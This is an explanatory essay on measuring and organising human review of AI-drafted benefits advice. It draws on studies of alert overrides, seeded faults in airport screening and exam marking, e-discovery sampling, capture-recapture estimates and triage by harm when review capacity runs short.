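People do sometimes choose a reason deliberately. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined alert overrides in the intensive care units of one American hospital. Doctors and other prescribers could override an alert without explanation or choose from up to six reasons, one of which was "inaccurate warning". They chose "inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides, and even those who used it most chose other reasons more often. Reviewers checked the 93 cases that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions.

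| Type of alert | Overrides marked "inaccurate warning" | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 61 (66%) |

The allergy cases revealed mistakes that could be fixed. For example, one patient's heparin allergy set off a warning about a salt solution because the software matched the saline in both products. In the drug interaction cases, prescribers gave the same reason for dismissing 15 warnings, but all 15 were accurate and should not have been dismissed. A team should therefore treat "the rule is wrong" as a reason to check the rule, not as proof.

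The hospital hardly used this information. Staff corrected only one patient's allergy list during the intensive care stay, and the hospital did not routinely use the overrides to improve its alerts. An older system had let doctors delete a wrong allergy when they overrode the alert. The benefits team could copy that design with a button that sends the rule and the reviewer's sentence to the next specification clinic.

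Free-text comments can also be informative. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, users typed 98 comments. Some disagreed with the recommendation, some said that the patient could not tolerate the drug or that another doctor should decide, and some complained that the alert interrupted their work. These comments call for different responses, and a menu that grouped them under "other" would have hidden the differences.

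Having to write a reason may change the decision. Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections has fallen in response to alerts that asked doctors to justify, in their own words, any antibiotic that went against the guidelines. Some of these alerts also told doctors that colleagues could see what they wrote, which may explain part of the effect. For drug alerts in general, however, requiring a reason doesn't seem to make doctors accept more of them.

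Requiring a reason for each override can also do harm. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues interviewed 16 prescribers at a London hospital where one alert appeared for every medicine until the doctor completed a risk assessment or gave a reason for overriding it. Several described losing concentration or finding that a prescription had not gone through. One had entered a long list of drugs and forgotten to press the override button for potassium, so the patient was never prescribed it. The study was small, covered one specialty, and didn't measure how often such things happen.

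For the benefits team, all this favours asking for reasons rarely. Two exceptions a day are few enough for reviewers to explain each in a sentence. They can first choose from a short menu, which makes the reasons easier to count, provided it includes "no time". Reviewers who can't give the true reason will give a false one, and when the queue is full, the true reason is likely to often be lack of time.

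### Nurses who fixed problems and told nobody

Many problems never reach a log because people deal with them and move on. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine American hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. The researchers saw 194 failures, of which 28 were errors and 166 were what the paper calls problems, such as missing medicines, broken equipment or a meal that didn't suit a diabetic patient.

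For 93% of the problems, the nurses did what they needed to keep caring for the patient and told nobody who could have removed the cause. One night nurse ran out of clean sheets and took some from another unit, including several extra sets for her colleagues, which left that unit with fewer. Only 7% of the responses counted as efforts to remove the cause, even though the researchers included any attempt to draw attention to a problem. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have prevented.

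The nurses were conscientious. Most of those the researchers watched for a whole shift stayed about 45 minutes late without pay. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths: nurses took personal responsibility for solving problems, units ran with no spare staff time, and managers left capable nurses to work on their own. Most of the nurses they interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope, and asking for help could look like incompetence. Solving a problem alone also felt good, which made nurses less likely to report it.

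The benefits team could easily fall into the same habit. Suppose one answer in ten contains a dead link to the rules, and a reviewer spends a minute finding the right page each time. At 540 answers a day, that takes 54 minutes, enough time to check 13 more answers. The person who maintains the links doesn't know they are broken, even though every reviewer does.

The study covered a small number of nurses, and the hospitals were not a representative sample. The researchers didn't test their remedies in an experiment, but they noticed that managers were more likely to hear about problems when those managers were on the unit in person. Nursing differs from desk-based review in many ways, but both involve people waiting for something they need now and problems that start in another department.

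### Blame, and logs that nobody reads

The nurses mostly didn't report problems that others had caused. We should expect people to report their own mistakes even less often. One of the few nurses who spoke up, about a colleague who had left a special bed on the wrong ward, began by saying "I don't want to get anyone in trouble".

Reviewers will record even fewer exceptions if the team uses the exception log to judge them. Suppose two reviewers each skip ten source checks in a month, but one records eight of them and the other records one. A manager who counts entries will criticize the more honest reviewer, and next month both will record one. The team can instead assess how well each person reviews through calibration rounds and samples that the reviewers don't choose.

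Individual error rates can help people learn if they come with the cases behind them. One radiology manager told each of his X-ray readers, for the first time, whether their errors were within the acceptable range. He also let them review the images they had misread and work out why they had missed a tumour. With the score alone, a reader might know they had to do better but not what to look for. A benefits reviewer who misses an outdated amount should see the letter and the source again. The reviewer could then show colleagues what made the fault hard to spot, since they might miss the same thing.

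Software can show how much reviewers leave out of the log. If it records that they approved 300 amounts in a month without opening the source, but the log contains only four exceptions to the rule requiring them to open it, most of the skipped checks went unrecorded. The team should ask why before relying on the log.

People also stay silent because nothing happens after they report a problem. A nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying". The simplest remedy is to name one person who reads every entry each week and replies to it, even if only to explain why nothing will change. With about ten exceptions a week, this might take half an hour.

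### From a missed fault to a changed practice

Suppose a client complains on 14 May. In April, the benefits team wrote to tell her that her savings were too high for her to claim, but the letter used last year's limit, and she would have qualified under the new one. The software shows that a reviewer approved the answer on 9 April after 1 minute 50 seconds, without a comment. That record isn't enough to conclude that a hurried check was to blame.

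The team should first find out what the reviewer saw. The software had saved a copy of the source page along with the draft. On 9 April, that page still gave last year's limit, because the benefits office didn't correct it until 20 April. A reviewer who followed the procedure exactly would have compared the draft with the page and found that they matched. Without the saved copy, the team would have opened the link in May, seen the right figure, and concluded that the reviewer had never checked the page.

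The written standard required reviewers to open the source behind every amount, but it didn't require them to check which year the page applied to. Reviewers who knew that limits change in April might have remembered to check.

The record should also include how busy the queue was. On 9 April, 620 answers arrived, which left about 3.5 minutes for each. This reviewer spent even less, and might have noticed the year at the top of the page with more time. Time pressure may have contributed to the mistake, but it wasn't enough to cause it by itself.

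Everyone who reads this account knows that the letter was wrong, which makes the fault look more obvious than it was. The team can correct for this by giving the same draft and saved page to three other reviewers, mixed in with their normal work. If reviewers miss this kind of fault 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that all three will approve the draft. If they miss it only 20% of the time, the chance is under 1%. Three approvals would therefore be strong evidence that the fault was hard to see and that retraining one person would achieve little.

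The standard should therefore tell reviewers to check amounts that change every year against the current year's official list, and the tool should show each source's date beside the draft. Reminding reviewers to take care with savings limits would be easier, but they will have forgotten the reminder by next April.

The team also rechecks its answers since 1 April that mention the savings limit, just as it rechecked earlier answers after adopting the deadline rule.

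Finally, the decision owner assigns each change to a named person with a deadline, and asks someone else to confirm that reviewers are following it as well as that the new sentence is in the standard. A month later, for example, the second person could read 20 recent answers about savings and see whether the reviewers opened the current list. If they did so for only 12, reviewers aren't yet following the change consistently.

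### Forty exceptions in a month

At the end of a month, the benefits team has 40 exceptions in its log, and 22 of them concern the rule that a second reviewer must read every answer that says payments will stop. Drug alerts are often concentrated in the same way. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where one combination of blood-thinning drugs accounted for half of the most severe interaction alerts. The software produced many false warnings because it checked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period and ignored facts about the individual patient. Repairing the rule made sense there, but switching the alerts off completely would have lost some useful warnings, because pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in 3.2% of them.

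The benefits team needs to know how often the rule applied. If it covered 1,100 answers, reviewers followed it 98% of the time and there may be little to discuss. If it covered only 110, the same number of exceptions would mean that reviewers set it aside for one answer in five.

Second readings of 88 answers found faults in 6, or about 7%. The team now has someone read the 22 answers that were skipped, which takes 88 minutes, and finds faults in 2, or about 9%. The skipped answers were evidently no safer than the rest. Even if the late readings had found no faults, that would have been weak evidence that the skipped answers were safe, because 22 clean answers are still compatible with a fault rate of up to about 13%.

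The reasons in the log divide the 22 exceptions into three groups.

| Reason in the log | Exceptions | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No second reader was free | 13 | Reserve time for second readings, then enforce the rule |
| The reviewer thought the rule covered only permanent stops | 6 | Clarify the wording and explain it to the reviewers |
| The benefits office had already told the client that payments would stop | 3 | Change the rule to exclude these answers, if a second reading adds nothing |

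Retraining would not help with the 13 cases that had no second reader, because those reviewers knew the rule. Strictly enforcing the rule, with no other change, would delay letters on the busiest days, and reviewers might begin to approve each other's answers without reading them. The rule applies to 110 answers a month, or between five and six a day, so second readings take only about 22 minutes a day. If the manager reserves that time for one reviewer each day, the software can hold these answers until each has two verdicts.

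The six misunderstandings all came from the same two reviewers. If the other four understood the rule correctly, a short conversation with those two may be enough, but adding "including temporary stops" to the standard takes almost no effort and will help new reviewers.

The three remaining cases are the best reason to change the rule, but the team should read those letters before it decides, because a client who already knows her payments will stop can still lose money if the answer gives the wrong appeal deadline.

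Suppose the log shows only five exceptions to this rule in the following month. Reviewers may be getting the required second readings, or they may have stopped logging exceptions because entries lead to questions. The software separately records which answers received two verdicts, and the manager can compare that record with the log in a few minutes.

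## How can a team tell whether its review catches faults?

The benefits team's software can confirm that an answer received two verdicts, but not that either was right. Managers often judge the review by figures they already have, such as the approval rate, the agreement between reviewers and the time per check, but all three can look good while reviewers miss faults.

On the invented day described earlier, the reviewers approved 84% of the answers and caught 40 of the 50 faults. If they had stopped reading and rejected 89 answers at random, they would still have approved 84% but caught only about 8 faults. Reviewers with a high kappa or AC1 can still agree on a faulty answer, and reviewers can work faster because they have stopped opening the sources.

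According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), regulators can use standards and thresholds to test an AI system's documentation or cybersecurity, but these methods don't easily show whether human oversight is effective. A team has a similar problem, because it has to estimate how many faults its reviewers miss. It can do this in at least four ways, each of which can go wrong.

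### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is a known fault that the team places in the queue to see whether reviewers catch it. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used one seeded fault per person, but a review team can seed faults routinely. A senior adviser takes an old answer that two people have confirmed as sound, changes one thing, such as replacing this year's savings limit with last year's, and puts it in the queue. The software records the reviewer's verdict and stops the answer from reaching a client. *Human review*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists a similar method, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option for checking that people who review AI decisions contribute meaningfully.

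Suppose the benefits team seeds 50 faults in a month and the reviewers catch 30, or 60%. The true catch rate could be quite different because 50 is a small number. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which has the limits

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of seeds, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50 seeds, the interval runs from about 46% to 72%. With 200 seeds and the same catch rate, it would run from 53% to 67%.

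The 50 seeds are too few to estimate any one reviewer's catch rate precisely. Each of the six reviewers sees about eight seeds, and a reviewer who catches five of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 31% to 86%. Ranking the reviewers fairly would take many months of seeds.

Planting more faults doesn't help if they are unlike the real ones. Obvious faults are the easiest to invent, so a team may overestimate its catch rate. If it plants unusually subtle faults, it may underestimate the rate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, has a design that a team could copy. For each paper, the researchers prepared a clean copy, to count false alarms, and three copies with planted errors. Each of the three contained four errors, one of each type, and each type was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. Spreading the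 errors out kept each copy closer to a typical paper. The researchers warn that their types of error may not match those that occur naturally, and that a "subtle" error of one type may be easier to find than a "subtle" error of another.

### Fake threats at airports and seeds in exam marking

Airports have used seeding for years. Software adds X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to scans of real passengers' bags, and screeners get feedback on whether they found them. Many countries require this. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of the fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

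In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the fake threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. About 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with it in a bag.

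The researchers think the system still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images look realistic. But they worry that screeners may learn to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons. The study didn't measure how much this raises the catch rate, so the 88% may overstate how well screeners would find a real gun. A benefits reviewer could likewise learn to spot seeds if they all came from the same few old cases.

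Examination boards in England mix responses that senior examiners have already marked, known as seeds, into the work they give examiners. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira report in *Marking consistency metrics* that seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's marking, and they analyse some 16.2 million seed markings from summer 2017. The examiner doesn't know which responses are seeds, and the candidate gets the senior examiners' mark whatever the examiner decides. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the senior examiners' marks may receive guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking.

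How far an examiner's mark may differ from the senior mark depends on the question. Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) gives the example of an 8-mark question that allows a difference of one mark either way, while a 1-mark question would probably allow none. In some systems, examiners also have to mark a few seeds acceptably each time they log on before they can start.

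The results vary a lot by subject. We calculate from the physics figures in an earlier edition, covering 2015 (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), that examiners awarded exactly the senior mark on about 95% of seeds. In the 2017 data, the estimated probability that a candidate receives the grade the senior examiners' marks would give ranges from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. More than one mark may be legitimate for an essay, so the lower figure doesn't mean that 48% of the grades were wrong. For the benefits team, seeds will work better for amounts and deadlines than for tone. Some boards have two examiners independently mark a random sample of longer answers, and the team could do the same for questions of judgement.

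Rhead and colleagues also explain how seeds can mislead. The senior mark may be wrong, examiners may remember a seed they have seen before, and a board could improve its figures by using only easy seeds. Ofqual has been reluctant to publish the figures for this reason. *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* describes Ofqual's concern that publishing them might compromise the live monitoring.

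### Re-checking approved answers

A team can avoid the problem of artificial faults by rechecking a random sample of approved answers. Someone checks them more thoroughly, without seeing the first reviewer's notes, and counts the faults.

A team that finds no faults in a sample of 300 approved answers may still be approving faulty ones. If a share *p* of all approved answers is faulty, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the team can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. The benefits team approves 9,020 answers in 20 working days, and 1% of those would be 90 faulty letters. For any sample without a fault, dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the upper limit on the fault rate at the same level of confidence.

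Lawyers face this problem when they search for evidence. In American lawsuits, each side has to give the other the relevant documents it holds, which may mean searching through millions. The documents it discards are like approved answers, because normally nobody looks at them again. Lawyers use the term elusion for the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug, the plaintiffs wanted the manufacturer to check a random sample of the documents it had excluded, large enough for a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence. The manufacturer objected to the cost. The judge, in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, found that it had given no evidence of an unreasonable burden and that the sample was appropriate for such a large case. He also remarked that parties may prefer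 not to know what a sample would show, since a bad result can lead to more expense. Managers who would have to pay for extra checks may also prefer not to know.

For a margin of 2 percentage points, the usual formula gives a sample of 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02², or 2,401 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on almost the same number, 2,399. This sample size is for the worst case, in which half of the discards are relevant. If only 1% are relevant, the same sample gives a margin of about 0.4 percentage points.

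Even a precise elusion figure doesn't show what share of the relevant documents the search found. If 1% of a million discarded documents are relevant, the search missed 10,000 relevant ones. That would be a good result if it found 200,000 others and a poor one if it found 5,000.

A court order in a case about chicken prices required a sample of 3,000 documents, including some that the review had kept (Gilbert, 2018, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*). When people had done the whole review, the sample contained 500 documents they had marked as relevant and 2,500 they had marked as irrelevant. A lawyer who knew the subject then judged all 3,000 in one mixed set, without knowing how anyone had classified them. A catch rate of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review under the order, but the importance of the missed documents also matters. This benchmark for lawyers doesn't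 show what catch rate is safe for letters about benefits.

The benefits team could apply the same method to a month of answers.

| Verdict | Answers | Sample | Faulty in sample | Estimated faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1,780 | 100 | 45 | 801 |
| Approved | 9,020 | 300 | 7 | 210 |

The estimated catch rate is 801 / (801 + 210), or 79%. Uncertainty about the seven faults alone means the rate could be anywhere from 65% to 89%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that people in the legal industry grossly exaggerate the accuracy of such estimates. It also objects to the idea that software needs this kind of test but human review doesn't.

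The person who re-checks the answers can miss faults too. If they overlook the same omissions as the first reviewer, the sample will appear to have fewer faults than it does, so they need more time and direct access to the rules.

Repeating a test until it passes also distorts the result. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes legal teams that search, test a sample, and search again if the sample fails. These teams are more likely to stop when a sample looks good by chance. If 2% of the benefits team's approved answers are faulty, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no faults. If the team tests a new sample of the same size every week, it has a 68% chance of at least one clean result within eight weeks, even if nothing improves. The team should decide the sample size and date in advance and report every result.

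### Two independent reviewers

Two people who check the same answers can help estimate how many faults both of them missed. Suppose one finds 30 faults, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second reviewer caught 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also catches 60% of all the faults, then 24 is 60% of the total, which must be 40. In general:

estimated total = (faults found by the first × faults found by the second) / faults found by both

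Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different faults, so they both missed about 4. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many animals live in an area, by marking the ones they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and the true total could plausibly be as high as 45.

The calculation assumes that a fault the first reviewer missed is no harder for the second to find, which is usually too optimistic. Suppose the answers also contain 10 missing deadlines that neither reviewer would notice. The true total is then 50 and they missed 14, but the estimate is still 40.

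Some faults can escape every reviewer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave them to several AI review systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People may miss different faults than AI systems do, but comparing two reviewers can't expose a kind of fault that both always miss. A team can plant omissions to check whether its reviewers miss them.

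False alarms cause the opposite problem. If each reviewer also rejects 10 sound answers that no other reviewer rejects, and the team counts these as faults, the estimated total rises from 40 to about 76. Someone has to confirm that each fault is real before the team calculates the total.

Double reading also takes a lot of time. About 9% of the team's answers are faulty, so the team needs to double-read over 400 to include around 40 faults. At 4 minutes each, the second readings take nearly 30 hours.

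### Complaints and reversals

Complaints and reversed decisions come from faults that had real consequences, but they arrive late, and many faults lead to neither. If 200 faulty letters go out in a month and 5% of the clients who receive them complain within three months, the team gets only 10 complaints. Clients wrongly told that they don't qualify may never apply, so the benefits office has no decision to reverse.

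These small numbers also vary by chance. If the team expects 10 complaints a month, it will get 15 or more in about 8% of months even if the review hasn't changed. A low number isn't reassuring either, as the flat rate of reversed changes at the software company showed.

The team should group complaints by the month in which it sent the letter and allow the same waiting period for each month. Otherwise the latest month will nearly always look best because its clients have had the least time to complain. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar analysis that Chan and colleagues proposed for AI developers. It would examine how serious each defect was, how long it took to discover, and how much human and automated review it had received. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this reveals problems only after the fact. Complaints are therefore most useful for finding types of fault to seed and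 are a poor way to estimate the catch rate.

### Testing whether people understand what they approved

Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, test people's understanding instead of counting faults. They are meant for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, where people increasingly approve AI-produced code and experiments. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and questions the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people get little notice, so they can't cram, and they may use AI tools to find and display the work but not to answer questions.

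The auditors ask team members what their work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail, and how they obtained the results. At least one person has to be able to answer questions about each important aspect. Nobody has to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field generally understands. The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause releases that depend on the work until the team fixes the gap, but it may not punish the individuals.

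Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to find at least one failure. If a share *f* of the work would fail, *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. At 10%, 22 audits give a 90% chance, and at 5%, it takes 45 audits to get the same chance. The formula assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, 22 audits at a 10% failure rate give a 68% chance.

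There are no results from actual audits yet. The paper's data concern code review in open-source projects, and its two worked examples are fictional. The proposed pilot would involve at least 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. It would test whether auditors agree with each other at least 90% of the time. But Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to find the problems.

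An audit can find reviewers who approve answers they couldn't have judged. It can't replace a catch rate, because a reviewer who understands the rules can still overlook a wrong amount at the end of a shift. The benefits team could try a ten-minute version in which a senior adviser picks a letter from the previous day and asks the reviewer why the client qualifies and what would change the answer. This goes well beyond what Bodkin and colleagues designed, though they suggest the method might suit other organisations.

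### Entrapment, lost time and gaming

Reviewers may see seeded faults as a trap, so it helps if the team announces the practice before it starts, including roughly how many faults it will plant, who will see the results and what will happen after a miss. The team keeps only the timing and content secret. Reviewers may then check more carefully than before, but if the seeding is permanent, the catch rate still reflects how they normally work.

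Reviewers are also more likely to accept the practice if the results lead to training. With seeds, they can go over a miss while they still remember the check. But a manager can't honestly promise that the results will never have other consequences. If a reviewer keeps missing serious faults after training, the team has to stop that person from approving letters alone, just as examination boards stop examiners. The team should say so at the start and base the decision on many more than eight seeds. Some reviewers will still dislike working under a permanent hidden test, even if the team has told them about it.

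Reviewing 50 seeds a month at 4 minutes each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, only about 0.5% of the team's checking time. Preparing them takes longer. The objection is stronger when the queue is full, because every seed then delays a real client. Training doesn't make up for that delay, so the team has to decide whether the measurement is worth the delay.

Gaming is harder to prevent. Reviewers can warn each other about a seeded fault, or reject anything that looks slightly odd. To limit this, the team can use each seed only once per reviewer, replace it after discussing it, and track false alarms as well as the catch rate. Managers can also game the results by choosing easy seeds to get a good figure. Announcing the practice doesn't prevent this, so someone who isn't accountable for the results should choose the seeds, and the team should keep the difficult ones even if they make the figures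 look bad.

### A monthly set of measures

The benefits team could start with the following measures.

| Measure | Amount | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults, by type | 50 a month | 8 hours, including preparation |
| Re-checks of approved answers | 300 a month | 30 hours |
| Re-checks of rejected answers | 100 a month | 10 hours |
| Complaints and reversals, by month of letter | All | 2 hours |
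| Double reading to estimate shared misses | 400 answers, every third month | 27 hours, plus time to confirm faults |

Without the double reading, this takes 50 hours a month, or 7% of the team's 720 hours of checking time. The re-checks take up most of those 50 hours. A team that doesn't have time for them could re-check 100 approved answers a month and combine the results from three months, but it would be slower to notice a change.

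The results are more useful together. In the examples above, reviewers caught 60% of the seeded faults, but the catch rate estimated from the re-checks was 79%. Part of the gap could be due to chance, but the breakdown of the seeds by type suggests another explanation.

| Type of seeded fault | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Missing deadline or exception | 15 | 4 (27%) |
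| Advice that doesn't fit the client | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| Total | 50 | 30 (60%) |

If four in five real faults are wrong amounts and the rest are split evenly between the other two types, these rates give an overall catch rate of 77%, close to the result of the re-checks. The 60% would then mostly reflect the mix of faults the team planted. But the people who did the re-checks may also have overlooked missing deadlines, so real omissions could be more common than they found.

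Either way, the team has found a weakness that an overall catch rate of 79% would have hidden. It could ask reviewers to note the deadline and any exceptions before they open the AI's draft, then plant another 15 omissions the following month. An increase from 4 catches to 9 could still be luck, but an increase to 12 probably wouldn't be.

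## What can a team give up when there is more to review than people can read?

If 1,000 answers arrive in a day, the benefits team won't have time to note the deadline before opening each draft. Its six reviewers have 2,160 minutes of checking time between them, and 1,000 full checks would take 4,000 minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, points out that reviewers then leave some answers unread or check each one less thoroughly, and that they catch fewer faults either way.

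The team can add reviewers, slow the intake, review less, or let the amount of checking fall without telling anyone. If the share of faulty answers stays the same, about 93 of the 1,000 are faulty.

| Choice | Delay | Faulty answers sent per day |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve reviewers, full checks | Minutes | 19 |
| Six reviewers, intake limited to 540 | 460 clients a day wait or go elsewhere | 10 |
| Six reviewers, full checks on a random 540, the rest sent unread | Little | 53 |
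| Six reviewers, average check of 2.2 minutes | Little | 19 if the miss rate stays at 20%, 53 if it reaches 57% |

Twelve reviewers would be enough for this volume, but the team has to recruit, train and calibrate six of them first. Drafts cost almost nothing to produce, so the volume can double again before the new reviewers are ready.

Slowing intake lets the team keep its full checks for the clients it takes on. The others may fare worse than if they had received an answer that no reviewer had read, because about 91% of the drafts are sound and a client who waits too long can lose the right to claim.

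The difference between the last two rows is smaller than it looks. Hurried checks on everything catch more faults than full checks on a random 540, unless hurrying pushes the miss rate above 57%. But when reviewers hurry unannounced, they skip whatever takes longest, usually opening the source, as readily for a letter that stops someone's payments as for one about opening hours. Managers still believe that every answer gets the full check, so nobody asks for more staff. A team that openly adopts a two-minute check for some answers can specify what the check includes and measure what it misses.

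### Sorting by harm and reversibility

If reviewers can't read everything, they should read the answers in which a mistake would do the most damage. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending people the ones that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large impact.

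In benefits work, whether a mistake can be reversed depends partly on whether a later check will catch it. If a client is wrongly told "you may qualify", they spend an evening filling in a form and the benefits office refuses the claim. But someone wrongly told "you do not qualify" probably never applies, so no later check corrects the mistake.

Suppose 400 of the day's answers say that a client doesn't qualify or that payments will stop, or involve a close deadline, and that these contain 70 of the 93 faults. Reviewers read all 400 in 1,600 minutes and a random 60 of the other 600 in 240 minutes, which takes 85% of their time. They miss 14 faults in the first group, and about 21 get through in the second. In total, 35 faulty answers go out instead of the 53 under a random cut, and most of those 35 do less harm. Faults are also nearly twice as common in what the reviewers now read, which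 may help if people overlook rare faults in text as they do in images.

The team has to choose the 60 at random. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), a paper on dividing work between people and AI, recommends full human reviews of a random sample because AI errors tend to repeat across cases, and people see fewer of them as the review budget shrinks. If the system starts giving last year's rate for one benefit, that mistake may appear in dozens of answers labelled low-risk.

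It is also easy to mistake a low-priority label for a finding that nothing is wrong. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes a workflow that used software and AI models to sort 56,198 web pages from German health insurers, material fairly similar to the benefits team's. The workflow gave 37,983 pages low priority. Another AI model then read 300 of these, deliberately chosen from the kinds of page most likely to have problems, and judged that 100 might need review. This proportion isn't an estimate for all the low-priority pages, and no human expert checked whether the model was right. Still, the result is reason enough not to assume that a low-priority page has no problems.

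The sorting also sent 21,452 passages for case-by-case review, which would take the benefits team about 40 days even at 4 minutes per passage. Software could not find the quoted words on the page for 13% of all the passages the AI reviewers recorded.

### Likelihood, harm and cost

A team could instead sort by how likely each answer is to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this wastes effort on faults that reviewers can't repair. They rank each answer by

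*r* × *c* × *h* / *q*

where *r* is the estimated chance that it is wrong, *c* is how readily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is the harm and *q* is the cost of the review. Take a draft with a 50% chance of a minor fault (*h* = 1) that a reviewer could correct half the time in 8 minutes. Its score is 0.03. A draft with a 20% chance of a fault three times as harmful, which a reviewer could correct 90% of the time in 4 minutes, scores 0.135 and should come first.

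In the test, half of 720 answers were wrong, and reviewers could look at 144. Whether ranked by risk alone or by the full formula, almost all the answers selected for review were wrong. Ranking by risk alone selected about 43 wrong answers that had enough evidence available to correct them, and the full formula selected about 102.

The benefits team shouldn't copy this ranking unchanged. It left more of the severe errors unread than sorting by risk did, and in one breakdown it skipped every answer that overstated how widely a claim applied, because those are hard to fix. Stopping a bad answer also earned no credit in the test, though a benefits reviewer can do that without knowing the right one. Park and colleagues work for a company in this field, and they set the values for harm and ease of repair themselves. For a team that can hold a letter back, how likely an error is and how much harm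 it would do matter more than how easy it is to fix.

The cost of a check also shows when a team should stop economising. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, sets its rule for involving people by weighing the cost of an undetected error against the cost of human review. For the benefits team, a check is worth its cost if

*p* × *c* × *H* > *R*

Here *p* is the chance of a fault, *c* is now the reviewers' catch rate, *H* is the cost of a fault and *R* is the cost of the check. At £20 an hour, a 4-minute check costs £1.33. In the low-risk group, 3.8% of answers are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of the faults in the answers they check, so a check pays for itself if a fault costs the client more than about £43. Many mistakes about benefits cost more than that, so the calculation the team uses to decide which answers to skip may also give its funders a reason to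 hire more reviewers.

### Limits on intake and on what the AI can do

A cap on unfinished work stops the queue from growing unnoticed. If the team allows at most 180 answers to wait and checks 540 a day, no answer waits much longer than a third of a working day. When the queue is full, the AI system stops drafting, and the website shows clients how long a reply will take or which number to call.

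The cap doesn't add capacity, so at 1,000 questions a day the team still has to decide what happens to the 460 above it, and must make sure that urgent ones can bypass it. But a cap turns a hidden loss of quality into a visible shortage, which someone with a budget can act on. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer, with separate limits for each level of risk. Above that load, the system must slow down, pause its low-priority AI agents or bring in more reviewers. To see when the limit is near, they suggest tracking how long items have been in the queue, how long reviewers spend on each one and what share of deliberately planted faults they catch. They report no trial of this control.

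Teams can also reduce the number of outputs that need approval by restricting what the AI system may produce. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 questions ask only for a payment date or a standard rate. A program can insert the figure from the official table into a paragraph that a reviewer has approved once, so people check the table instead of 250 letters. A mistake in the table would reach all of those clients, so the table needs a much longer check than any single letter. The team could also bar the system from writing "you do not qualify" and have an adviser answer those questions, although that moves work to the adviser.

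### Confident errors

A team can have people read only the answers that the AI system rates as low-confidence. This works for errors in those answers but can hide errors in the rest.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three small language models to calculate figures from company reports. Each model answered each question once and then eight more times. Wang counted the original answer as confident if all eight repeats matched it. On the main set of questions, between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

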